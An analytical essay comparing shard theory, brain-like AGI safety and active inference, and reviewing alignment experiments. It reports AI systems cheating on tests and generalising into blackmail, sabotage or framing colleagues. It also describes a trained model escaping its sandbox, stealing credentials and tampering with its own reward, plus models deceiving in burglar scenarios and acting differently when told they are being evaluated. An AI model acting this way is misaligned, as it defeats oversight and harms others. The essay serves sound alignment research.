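Byrnes accepts that the cortex predicts its input and learns from its errors, and his own theory depends on this. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* argues against the claim that one principle explains the whole brain, including the brainstem circuit that regulates the heart. Byrnes calls the principle an unfalsifiable tautology and notes that Friston agrees. A tautology can still be useful, as many mathematical theorems are, so Byrnes asks whether this one helps anyone understand the brain. He reports that every claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to explain without it.

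Byrnes gives the example of a thermostat, which in the language of active inference "predicts" a constant temperature that the heater then makes come true. He asks what would happen if the switch were a bit sticky, or if the heater could come on only once an hour. Someone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback controller can answer easily, and he bets that someone who thinks of it as a predictor would struggle. He also thinks that using "predict" this way hides an important difference. A weather-forecasting computer, like the cortex, produces a signal designed to match a later one, and a thermostat does not.

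In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston points out that the founding papers are full of phrases such as "as if" and "appears to". In *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) likewise reject the charge that the principle's users confuse their model with the thing it models. These answers defend the principle against the thermostat example, but they weaken it as a theory of motivation. If a thermostat acts only as if it had predictions, the principle alone can't show that an animal's preferences really are predictions.

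Byrnes's most specific objection is that perception and action pose different learning problems. When a prediction fails, the brain finds out what it should have predicted, but a failed action doesn't reveal which action would have worked, so the brain has to try others. One equation can describe both problems, but the brain would still need at least partly different algorithms to solve them. The 2009 simulation gives his objection some support, since the agent learned with its engine off and drove with its learning off.

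*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* accepts that the two processes may be separate, but holds that they form one system and are worth studying together, because animals perceive in order to act. It also defends the principle's generality, arguing that a vocabulary that fits any agent could be useful for AI safety because nobody knows what design the first AGI will have. Byrnes had asked for a useful claim about the brain, and the reply offers DishBrain, a 2022 experiment in which neurons in a dish controlled the paddle in a simplified game of *Pong*. The neurons received unpredictable electrical stimulation after a miss. They seemed to improve within five minutes, as they should if neurons act to avoid surprise.

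This evidence is thin. A commenter on *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* thought the cultures had improved only very slightly at the game, and added that neurons might have some property that amounts to reinforcement learning. The second point matters more, because unpredictable stimulation could work as a punishment.

The tautology charge is fair against the free energy principle but less fair against active inference, which makes falsifiable claims. For example, an agent that prefers to get food with probability 0.8 should choose a 90 per cent chance of food over a guarantee of it, while a reward maximizer should choose the guarantee.

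### What shard theory may have borrowed

Kulveit's complaint about shard theory was almost the opposite. He thought most of it was roughly right, but nearly all the right parts had already appeared in work on active inference and *predictive processing*, the wider family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its own input. He thought the new parts, such as the claim that genes can't access learned concepts, were confused. He also thought the new vocabulary did harm by making it harder for alignment researchers to find the existing research and for outsiders to contribute. But he credited Pope and Turner with getting people at AI companies to think about the structure of human values.

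Much of this seems right. CHAI itself describes shard theory as starting from predictive processing as well as reinforcement learning. The bidding has a precedent too, since the science writer Stephan Guyenet had described regions of a lamprey's brain as making competing bids to control its muscles.

Shard theory and active inference disagree about what creates a preference. Active inference uses prediction to explain what a person wants as well as what she knows. For example, a girl might grow up watching her family give money to strangers but never be praised for doing the same. Under active inference, she may come to expect that people like her give, and then act to fulfil that expectation. Under shard theory, her preference must come from some reward, perhaps her parents' approval on other occasions.

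### Where the preferences come from

In active inference, some preferences are inborn, because natural selection has left animals that expect the conditions in which their kind survives. Others come from experience. In the 2009 paper, rewards "are just sensory states that are visited frequently", and changing someone's behaviour means putting them in a new environment until they expect something else. Habits can form in a similar way. In *Active inference and learning*, an agent that keeps pursuing a goal learns which state normally follows which, and can then act on that pattern.

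Experience is a doubtful source of preferences, because people often get used to things they don't want. A child who has been hungry for years expects to be hungry tomorrow but still wants food. In December 2024 Byrnes added to his critique the objection that people can want something without expecting it, or the reverse. He had found no answer in the literature that made sense to him.

A supporter can answer that the child has two sets of beliefs, a forecast that changes with experience and a fixed, inborn preference for food. Expected free energy does keep the two separate, but calling the preference a belief then explains very little. Da Costa and colleagues note that the logarithm of a preference can be read as a reward, and vice versa. In the food example, ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 is 1.39, so the inborn preference has the same effect as an innate drive that makes food worth 1.39 more than no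 food. The theory then leaves open what evolution built in, just as temporal-difference learning does. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* more or less accepts this, treating preferences as an assumption of active inference that the free energy principle need not explain.

An AI system's developers would have to supply its preferences. They could write them down, which would let anyone inspect them. But the formula gives the lowest risk to a plan whose predicted probabilities exactly match the preferred ones. A system that preferred "nobody gets hurt" with probability 0.99 would therefore rate a plan with a 1 per cent chance of injury above a perfectly safe one (a risk of 0 against 0.01). If the developers wrote 1 instead, every plan with any chance of injury would have infinite risk, and the system couldn't tell a small danger from a large one.

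They could also let the system learn its preferences from what it observes, as the car did. The closest current practice is pre-training language models. If expectations learned this way can become preferences, much of what a model seems to care about could come from the people it has read about, before reinforcement learning begins. The analogy is loose, because a language model that predicts the next word doesn't act to make the world match its prediction.

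Active inference agents that learn about rewards usually treat the reward signal as an observation, and their designers make it the one the agents most prefer. Such an agent is built to want reward, so Turner's argument that reward need not become the goal is no reason to be reassured about it.

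## What trained AI systems show about reward and learned values

Shard theory is easier to test on AI systems than on people because developers know which rewards a system received and can inspect the trained network, change one thing and run it again. Turner and his collaborators started with a small network that solves mazes.

### The maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that another group had trained by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right corner of the maze, so going to the corner earned the same reward as going to the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

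Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the network had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the network's choice correctly 82 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for always guessing "cheese". One of these distances, the straight line from the fork to the cheese, helped predict the choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps. That would be odd for a planner looking for the shortest route, since cheese just behind a wall may be a long walk away. The researchers concluded that being close to the cheese activates the goal of getting it.

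About halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of activations that roughly match the layout of the maze) tracked where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. When they raised just one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network, the network often moved to the matching spot in the maze instead of to the cheese. Places far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to steer to, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other cheese-seeking circuits.

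These results fit shard theory well. The network has two goals, and it pursues the cheese more strongly when the cheese is near, much as people are moved more by a drowning child close by than by a distant one. But Mini and colleagues chose this network because it was already known to pursue the wrong goal, so finding two goals did not test the theory. Machine learning also explains the result just as well without reference to the brain. The rewards never distinguished the cheese from the corner, and a network that processes an image in small patches could easily respond more strongly to things that are close together in the picture.

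### The same training with different instructions

In Turner's pizza example, the same bite could make someone value friends more or value reward more, depending on what they were thinking at the time. Researchers can roughly test this idea in language models by changing what a model is told during training while keeping the desired answers the same.

One such technique is *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompts explicitly ask for a trait that the developers do not want. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) tested it in a toy setting where training favoured playful, brief answers. With neutral training prompts, the model learned both traits. When the training prompts asked for brevity, its later answers were almost as playful but had almost none of the extra brevity.

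The policy-gradient formula may explain this. With a reward of 1, the step towards a brief answer is 1 − p, where p is the probability of a brief answer before the update. If p is 0.5 without the instruction, the step is also 0.5. When the instruction has already raised p to 0.98, the step is only 0.02, so the model learns little about being brief.

Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, studied a more worrying trait. Models trained on examples of insecure code can become malicious on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, the trained model rarely showed malice by default. But it had still learned the trait. Telling the model it was evil easily brought the malice back, and even the prompt "You write secure code" brought back some of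 it.

Of the results on language models, these come closest to something shard theory predicted. What the model learned depended on what its prompt said during training, and a context-dependent shard would look like a trait that stays dormant until a similar prompt appears. However, the prediction comes from how training updates a network, and it can be derived from the factor 1 − p without any reference to dopamine. The insecure-code experiment also trained the model on example answers, without reward.

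### Teaching reasons

Even training data in which every action is right can teach a model surprisingly little. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to stop Anthropic's models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where a model might blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it still did such things:

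| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI acts well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the AI isn't in a dilemma and takes no action, and the data set was about a twenty-eighth the size of the one in the row above. The quality of the data mattered a great deal, though. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's constitution, the rate was 19 per cent. On a broader set of alignment tests, training on the advice also gave better results than training on the dilemmas.

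Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 misbehaved because its safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so when it had to act by itself with software tools in an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what pre-training had taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, which fits this explanation. The researchers therefore also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and in their experiments such gains survived later reinforcement learning.

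Shard theory has some trouble explaining this, because reading a story about an admirable AI earns no reward. The theory also gives little reason to expect that a shard built by giving advice in a chat would control what the model does alone with tools. A shard theorist could say that training strengthened ethical thoughts that come up in both situations. That is possible, and it would also explain why the model learned more from reasons than from actions, but nobody could have used this account to predict that advice would do better than 10,000 examples of good conduct. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation, that the model has learned what kind of character to play, doesn't depend on neuroscience.

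The evidence does not show that good character now spreads reliably. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for another Anthropic team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Shard theory can easily explain these narrow effects. But if it can also explain training that spreads, it needs to predict before the experiment which will happen, and so far it doesn't.

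### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that once models learned to cheat at programming tasks during reinforcement learning, they also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming. One trick was to end the program with a success signal before the tests of their code could run. The models had learned about such tricks either from their prompts or from documents in earlier training.

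Researchers outside Anthropic couldn't check its result directly because they had neither Claude's weights nor its training environments. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. Cheating was easy to produce, at least when the prompt described the tricks, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One small model trained on documents describing the tricks framed a colleague in 65 per cent of trials of one test, but its average misbehaviour rate across all the tests was 12.8 per cent. Unlike Anthropic, they found that training on the documents raised misbehaviour in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to attribute the misbehaviour to the rewards alone.

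*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, without such documents. The model sometimes found new tricks in new environments, but otherwise it mostly sought success or reward where that was fairly easy. It did not become broadly malicious.

The mild result fits shard theory better than Anthropic's result does. A shard for getting past tests should be active when there are tests to get past, and it isn't obvious why it would make a model frame a colleague. This is easier to explain in terms of character, since a model that has learned to cheat may come to act like the kind of AI that cheats, and in stories that kind of AI does other bad things. That would also explain why telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable can reduce the damage, since the model gets the same reward but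 no longer gets it for disobeying.

One result in the replication does resemble Turner's pizza example. Golechha and colleagues sometimes added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. With the penalty, the model often cheated while writing that it would solve the problem honestly. Without it, the model reasoned openly about the cheat and then misbehaved more in other tests. Perhaps thinking about cheating at the moment of reward makes the misbehaviour spread. Golechha and colleagues suggest instead that the models with the penalty had memorised the trick. The penalty might also limit misbehaviour simply by limiting how much the model changes.

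### Models that side with the grader

None of these experiments tests Turner's best-known claim, that reinforcement learning by itself won't make reward an agent's main goal. The claim is hard to test because a model whose goal is to do the task usually behaves like one whose goal is a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. In the other's, these preferences were swapped. If the copies then differ in the direction of what each was taught the grader rewards, beliefs about the grader must influence their behavior more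 than beliefs about the leaders do.

The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leaders. In the reported test, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could only finish its task by breaking the promise.

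| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 programming tests where only style was at stake, such as single or double quotation marks, the model also tended to side with the grader more as training went on. Its preferences between the users, the leaders and European law served as a control, since they should matter little to a programmer, and these changed comparatively little.

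The researchers put the beliefs into the weights because a model that reads about a grader in its prompt may realise it is being tested. A tentative blog post by peralice (2026) gives some evidence that this is a real problem. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when an added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent.

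In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a large model, Hacker-Opus, on 80 of the company's own environments that they knew a model could cheat in. In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward function. The version it was trained from never made unauthorised attacks. But Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when there was no clear grader or when no bad action would score well, and the researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the task at hand.

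These two studies count against Turner's forecast. The test he set was a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward. The o3 result falls short of that test because the grader in the promise test was said to reward finishing the task. Hacker-Opus's tampering and theft of an answer key come much closer, but the researchers had picked environments that rewarded cheating and did not offer it Turner's exact choice.

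Turner's underlying argument, that reward does not automatically become the goal, holds up better. Hacker-Opus behaves well when there is no grader, as one would expect if its interest in reward were a shard. But Højmark and colleagues have a simpler explanation for why the interest grows, which is that working out what the grader will reward is a strategy that works in nearly every environment. Turner considered that possibility in 2022 and thought that training would favour an interest in the tasks themselves just as strongly, but for late o3, at least in these tests, it apparently did not.

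### "Dopamine neurons" in language models

Other researchers have looked inside language models for something like the brain's reward signals. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 70B three simple reinforcement learning problems as text. The model learned to solve them within the prompt, without any change to its weights. Using a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler features, the researchers found some that closely matched temporal-difference errors. Interfering with these features changed how the model computed both the errors and its predicted rewards, so the features played a causal role in those computations.

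Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, used the brain's vocabulary more freely. Their reward is 1 if the model's final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. They use "value neurons" for the few activations, under 1 per cent of those in a layer, from which a small extra network can predict this reward before the model starts to answer. Their "dopamine neurons" carry information about how much each paragraph of reasoning has changed the chance of success. If a paragraph raises that chance from 0.3 to 0.8, the prediction error is 0.5 without discounting.

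The value neurons' predictions were modestly accurate, averaging 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Question length alone scored 0.62. The dopamine neurons were more useful. When Xu and colleagues had models write four candidates for each paragraph and used these neurons to choose among them, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems averaged 72 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for random choice.

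One model normally solved 75.2 per cent of the mathematics problems. When Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in a single layer to zero, it solved an average of 20.3 per cent over four layers. Doing the same to random neurons left it at 74.6 per cent. Factual recall hardly changed in the layer where they tested it. They still call this preliminary. The neurons they chose may overlap with ones that have very large activations, and setting those to zero could do damage that has little to do with reward.

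Even if the signals are exactly what their names suggest, they would be predictions of reward, and predicting reward is different from having a learned value. A chess commentator can tell when a game turns without caring who wins. A model that solves mathematics problems needs some way to detect that a line of reasoning has gone wrong, and losing it would hurt performance whether or not the model wanted a good score. The "reward" in Xu and colleagues' experiments was also the researchers' marking of the answers, which the model did not receive while it worked.

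The comparison with dopamine is also weak because Llama's weights stay the same, so whatever it learns from the error signal is gone when the prompt ends. When Steinberg and colleagues stimulated rats' dopamine neurons, the rats learned something that lasted until the next day. Llama had also learned only to predict text, so a network can develop something like a temporal-difference error without being trained with rewards. Finding such an error is therefore no evidence that rewards shaped the network's values.

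Shard theory made no prediction about these signals, and Byrnes does not apply his model to language models at all. Nor does anyone need the brain to explain them. Xu and colleagues motivate their search with a formula from reinforcement learning that holds for an ideal agent which maximises reward but keeps some randomness in its choices:

log π(action) = (Q − V) / τ

Here Q is the value of taking the action, V is the value of the present situation and τ sets the amount of randomness. The choices of such an agent show how much better each action is than the agent's average prospects, so we might expect a network that chooses well to carry some information about value. Xu and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proof, because no language model is an ideal agent of this kind.

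Better evidence of wanting would come from changing what a model thinks will be rewarded and seeing whether its actions change accordingly, as Højmark and colleagues did. They also cite a similar experiment on a model's internals. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of the grader and that its unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

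## Research outside universities and how it was received

Most of the language model experiments that bear on these theories came from AI companies and government institutes. Byrnes developed his theory without a university post. Turner had one at CHAI, but he and Pope published shard theory on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where mostly other alignment researchers check the arguments.

### From a hobby to a job

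Byrnes has a doctorate in physics from Berkeley and worked as a physicist in academia and industry, according to the notes for his talk *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*. In a 2022 interview on the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired, *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, he says that one job introduced him to machine learning and brain-computer interfaces. He also says that he took up AGI safety as a hobby, hoping to learn enough to leave intelligent comments on other people's blog posts.

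That was in 2019. His web page *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety* lists more than 100 posts and talks from the following five years. A grant from Beth Barnes and the Centre for Effective Altruism's donor lottery funded the work from March 2021. Jed McCaleb and the nonprofit Astera Institute have supported him since August 2022. In October 2022 he was Astera's only full-time safety researcher, and he guessed that 100 to 200 people worldwide worked full time on AGI safety.

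This arrangement let him spend years on a question that few neuroscience departments would have paid him to study. But he has no laboratory, so he depends on experiments that other people designed for other purposes.

Shard theory also grew through MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Turner was a mentor there, and the maze study came out of that work.

### Forum posts and changelogs

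Byrnes published the fifteen posts of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* between January and May 2022. He sends drafts to a few people before posting, answers comments, and logs later changes at the bottom of each post. Marblestone, Cannell and Cameron Berg were among those who commented on drafts of the series. Berg later worked on self-other overlap, another alignment idea from neuroscience.

In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes reports that he rethought and rewrote his posts on social drives after his coworker Seth Herd found a critical mistake in an early draft. Another reader's patient questions in the comments led him to write *Reward button alignment*.

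Research outside universities is less dependable on specialist points, because no expert has to review a post before it is published. Byrnes's 2021 post on dopamine was up for 19 months before he added a warning about its errors. Journal reviewers might have caught some of them, though a journal probably would not have printed the warning so prominently. Byrnes has also revised the series, so a claim cited from the 2022 version may no longer be there.

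Several people told Byrnes that they wanted to cite the series but could not put forum posts in a bibliography, and a couple of others had printed it out. In 2025 he therefore posted it as a PDF of more than 200 pages on a preprint server, which hosts papers that have not been peer reviewed.

### Who took notice

The most favorable response from someone with a background in neuroscience is Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, which calls Byrnes's work a "remarkable synthesis". Marblestone supports Byrnes's view with a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect roughly this pattern if evolution specified the inborn part of the brain in detail and left the rest to learn. We might also expect it if those regions have many separate jobs, such as controlling breathing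 and body temperature, so the count doesn't show that they train the cortex.

His evidence from fruit flies is more specific. Flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of the brain region where the fly learns associations. This looks like a small set of thought assessors, each with its own teaching signal, though a fly's brain is very different from a human's.

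Marblestone also names a precedent from 2012, when Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman proposed that infants have an inborn detector for one object making another move. The object causing the movement is usually a hand, so an infant can use the detector to learn to recognise hands. People tend to look at what their hands are doing, so the infant can then use hands to learn to work out where someone is looking. Ullman and colleagues built a computational model of this process, which is the same kind of bootstrapping that Byrnes needs to explain social instincts.

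Marblestone qualifies his endorsement, saying that the details are far from validated and that testing them without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition". He thinks testing would take brain-mapping megaprojects, new research groups and more than a few years. He is also not an independent judge, because he commented on Byrnes's drafts and Byrnes had built on his 2016 paper.

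On Brain Inspired, the host was interested in the neuroscience but not very worried about AGI. He had struggled with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* because almost every sentence seemed to begin with "if", and a chain of ifs soon becomes improbable. Five steps with a 50% chance each, for example, leave about 3%. Byrnes replied that many paths lead to AGI mattering a great deal, including one with a trillion AIs of roughly human ability and no single superintelligence. Ten independent paths with a 3% chance each would give about a 26% chance that at least one happens. Byrnes's reply is good if the paths are independent, but they would all fail together if, say, nobody could build AGI.

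The other responses are weaker evidence about whether the theories are right. CHAI summarised shard theory in a paragraph and credited it with explaining a range of human biases and "quirks", but Turner worked there. The Future of Life Institute, which already campaigned about the risks of AI, interviewed Byrnes for its podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous* (2025).

### Do neuroscientists use it?

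There is little sign that neuroscience laboratories have taken up these theories. The laboratories in the dopamine dispute base their arguments on experiments with mice and sugar water, none of which set out to test thought assessors or shards. Sciety, a site that collects reviews of preprints, lists no reviews or discussion of Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. Citation counts are not yet a good measure of its reception, because the series had no citable version for its first three years and the usual databases cover forum posts poorly. Individual neuroscientists have read parts of it, and a correction from Nathaniel Daw led Byrnes to drop an argument.

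Vocabulary may be part of the reason. Kulveit complained that shard theory's new terms hid older research and kept specialists out, and someone who studies the hypothalamus is unlikely to search for "Steering Subsystem". But academic publication doesn't guarantee readers either. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes regrets that the book by Ellis and Solms, the closest match to his own hypothesis, got very little attention.

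Another reason is that much of the work doesn't give experimenters anything definite to test. A laboratory can test whether dopamine falls when a mouse jumps away from a reward, but a theory that doesn't yet specify which cells mark a person as a friend is hard to test.

### Self-other overlap

AE Studio went from neuroscience to an experiment much faster. It is a consulting business of more than 160 people that worked on brain-computer interfaces and now funds alignment research from its profits, focusing on ideas it thinks others neglect. Marc Carauleanu leads its work on self-other overlap. Carauleanu's *Self-Other Overlap* traces the idea to research on empathy and altruism.

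In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) draw on findings from brain scans. In people who have performed extreme acts of altruism, the anterior insula responds more similarly to their own distress and to another person's. In people with psychopathic traits, responses to their own pain and to other people's are less similar. The researchers reasoned that an AI system might deceive less if it represented other people more like it represents itself.

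The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differ only in whom they concern. In one, the model wants to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob wants to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The training uses no reward. It pushes the average squared difference between the network's activations for the two prompts at one layer towards 0. For example, if two activations are 0.2 and 0.9 for the first prompt and 0.6 and 0.5 for the second, each activation differs by 0.4 between the prompts, and the average squared difference is 0.16.

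In the test, the model and a burglar called Bob both want an expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The researchers trained five versions of each model and tried each on 250 variations of the test. In a second scenario, a treasure hunt, the models deceived Bob almost every time before training.

| Model | Deceived Bob before training | When told to be honest | After training | After training, in the treasure hunt |
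|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

The effect is large, and it carried over to a story outside the training data in the two larger models but not in the smallest. The starting rate seems to depend on the set-up, because the conference abstract of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* gives 95.2 per cent for the same small model. The two larger models' scores on a general ability test fell slightly, from 8.81 to 8.40 and from 8.96 to 8.5 out of 10.

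A second experiment is closer to the concerns of shard theory. One simulated agent had information on which of two landmarks was the goal, and earned extra reward by luring another agent to the wrong one. After overlap training, it moved much more like an agent trained without that incentive, even though luring still earned extra reward. Part of the training also kept its movements close to its earlier ones.

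The main objection is that an assistant has to distinguish itself from other people. Someone who asks for a sandwich does not want the AI to make one for itself. Byrnes thinks this problem makes the whole proposal unworkable. The burglar test can't reveal the problem, because the room that the model would suggest to itself is also the honest answer to Bob, so training the model to treat the two cases alike is bound to make its answer to Bob more honest.

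Carauleanu and colleagues reply that they adjust only one layer, use prompts written for the task, and could add a penalty for losing useful distinctions. They also asked the models where Bob thought an object was after he had seen it somewhere else. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent in two models and fell to 95.2 per cent in the largest. This is reassuring about whether the models can still track another person's beliefs, but the sandwich example concerns whose wants the model serves, which this test did not measure.

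Byrnes raised another objection based on the prediction error account. If a child sees a friend eat a biscuit, self-other overlap makes her brain predict a sweet taste worth 1. No taste arrives, so the error is −1, and she learns to predict less next time. Enough of these errors should teach her brain to separate the friend from herself. Carauleanu agreed that this pressure exists, but expected stronger incentives to preserve the overlap. Byrnes suspects that the brain has special mechanisms that protect it, and wants to know what they are before anyone copies the result. The objection matters less for a language model whose weights stay fixed after training than for an AGI that keeps learning.

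Readers on the forum also disagreed about whether the overlap would last. One thought a capable AI would notice that it was different from other people and might decide to undo the training. Another thought the training had an advantage over methods that reward good answers, because a scheming model can fake an answer more easily than it can fake its activations. The burglar and treasure hunt scenarios don't settle this, because in both the models were following a prompt that gave them their goals.

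### Opinions that Byrnes keeps to himself

Byrnes keeps many of his opinions on dopamine unpublished because they might speed up work on AGI without making it safer. He would publish one if he needed it to make an important point about safety.

He fears that developers will understand how the brain learns before they understand its inborn drives, so he writes freely about the drives and is more careful about the learning.

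Only correct opinions are likely to help a developer, and Byrnes can't be sure which of his are correct until somebody checks them. His published views on the anatomy of dopamine needed a great deal of correction, and his private views have had less scrutiny. Keeping his more precise views private also makes it harder for him to answer readers who object that his model would fit almost any recording.

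He could show them to a few neuroscientists in confidence, which would catch some errors but give other readers no new reason to trust the theory. Dopamine laboratories publish whatever they find, so his silence slows developers down only if he has noticed something useful that those laboratories have missed. If he has, he may be right to keep quiet, but outsiders can't tell whether he has.

### What became of the three agendas

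The people behind shard theory have mostly moved on to other work. Pope and Nora Belrose later argued that AI is easy to control, and Byrnes published a reply in December 2023. Turner joined Google DeepMind. Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety, published in late 2025, lists him under inoculation prompting, which continues shard theory's focus on what a model is told while it learns.

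The same review lists AE Studio under neglected approaches. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in most of them. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) takes inspiration from self-other overlap but describes it as driven mainly by intuition and dependent on finding the right representations of self and other inside the network. The paper proposes to derive artificial empathy from first principles instead.

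Byrnes is still working on the problem he began with. At the end of 2025 he had two rough plans for aligning a brain-like AGI and thought both had severe problems. One is to put good desires in the AGI directly, but he doubts they would last as it kept learning and encountered new ideas. The other is to give it something like human social instincts. His biggest worry there is that those instincts may produce decent behaviour only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives among other people who can stand up to it.

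Byrnes also expected language models to stop improving before they reached AGI, and joked that they would stop "any day now". *My research agenda and work*, another alignment researcher's plan, is based on the opposite expectation, that the first AI able to take control will probably be a language model with added systems for continuous learning and planning, though its author accepts that Byrnes's kind of AGI could overtake such a system. Byrnes planned to spend 2026 looking for reward functions and training environments that would work, or for a proof that none exist.

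## How to judge an alignment argument that cites neuroscience

Few people who read about shard theory or brain-like AGI can check the neuroscience themselves, and few neuroscientists have checked it for them. A reader can still test such an argument by writing it out as a chain of claims, from the brain to the AI system, and asking seven questions:

1. Have other researchers replicated the finding, with enough subjects?
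2. Did the researchers intervene or only observe, and in which species and task?
3. Do specialists dispute the finding?
4. Does the argument reason backward from brain activity to a mental process?
5. Would the method give the right answer in a system that people already understand?
6. Does the AI system share the feature that does the work in the argument?
7. Would the conclusion stand without the neuroscience?

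The last question is often the quickest to answer, so it is a good place to start. If the conclusion follows from how AI training works, the reader can judge the argument without the neuroscience.

### Is the finding reliable?

A study's *statistical power* is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. *Power failure* (2013) reported that neuroscience studies have a median power of 21 per cent. Power this low makes studies miss real effects and makes their positive results less trustworthy. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, 20 of them true, and a false idea has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. With 21 per cent power, about four true ideas and four false ones pass, so a positive result is about as likely to be wrong as right. With 80 per cent power, 16 true ideas pass along with the same four false ones, so four out of five positive results are right.

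In *Power-up* (2017), Nord, Valton and colleagues reanalysed the 730 studies behind that figure and found large differences between fields. Median power was 11 per cent in studies linking particular genes to traits, 32 per cent in brain imaging and 47 per cent in neurochemistry. It therefore makes more sense to check the power of the cited experiment than to distrust all of neuroscience.

Sample size matters most when researchers try to link differences between people's brains to differences in their abilities or mental health. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues looked for such links in data from about 50,000 people (*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, 2022). In a sample of 25, a typical size for brain imaging studies, chance could shift a correlation by about 0.5 in either direction. The largest correlation that held up in new people was 0.16.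 In samples of under 500, only about 5 per cent of links between a single brain feature and a single trait replicated. Spisak, Bingel and Wager replied that studies which combine many brain regions into one prediction can replicate with fewer people (*Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, 2023).

Marek and colleagues exempt experiments that intervene in the brain or compare the same person under different conditions from their warning about small samples, because the effects are larger. Many of the dopamine experiments on rats and mice intervene in the brain or make such comparisons, so their small numbers of animals are less worrying. The warning applies better to the brain scans behind self-other overlap, some of which were of people with psychopathic traits.

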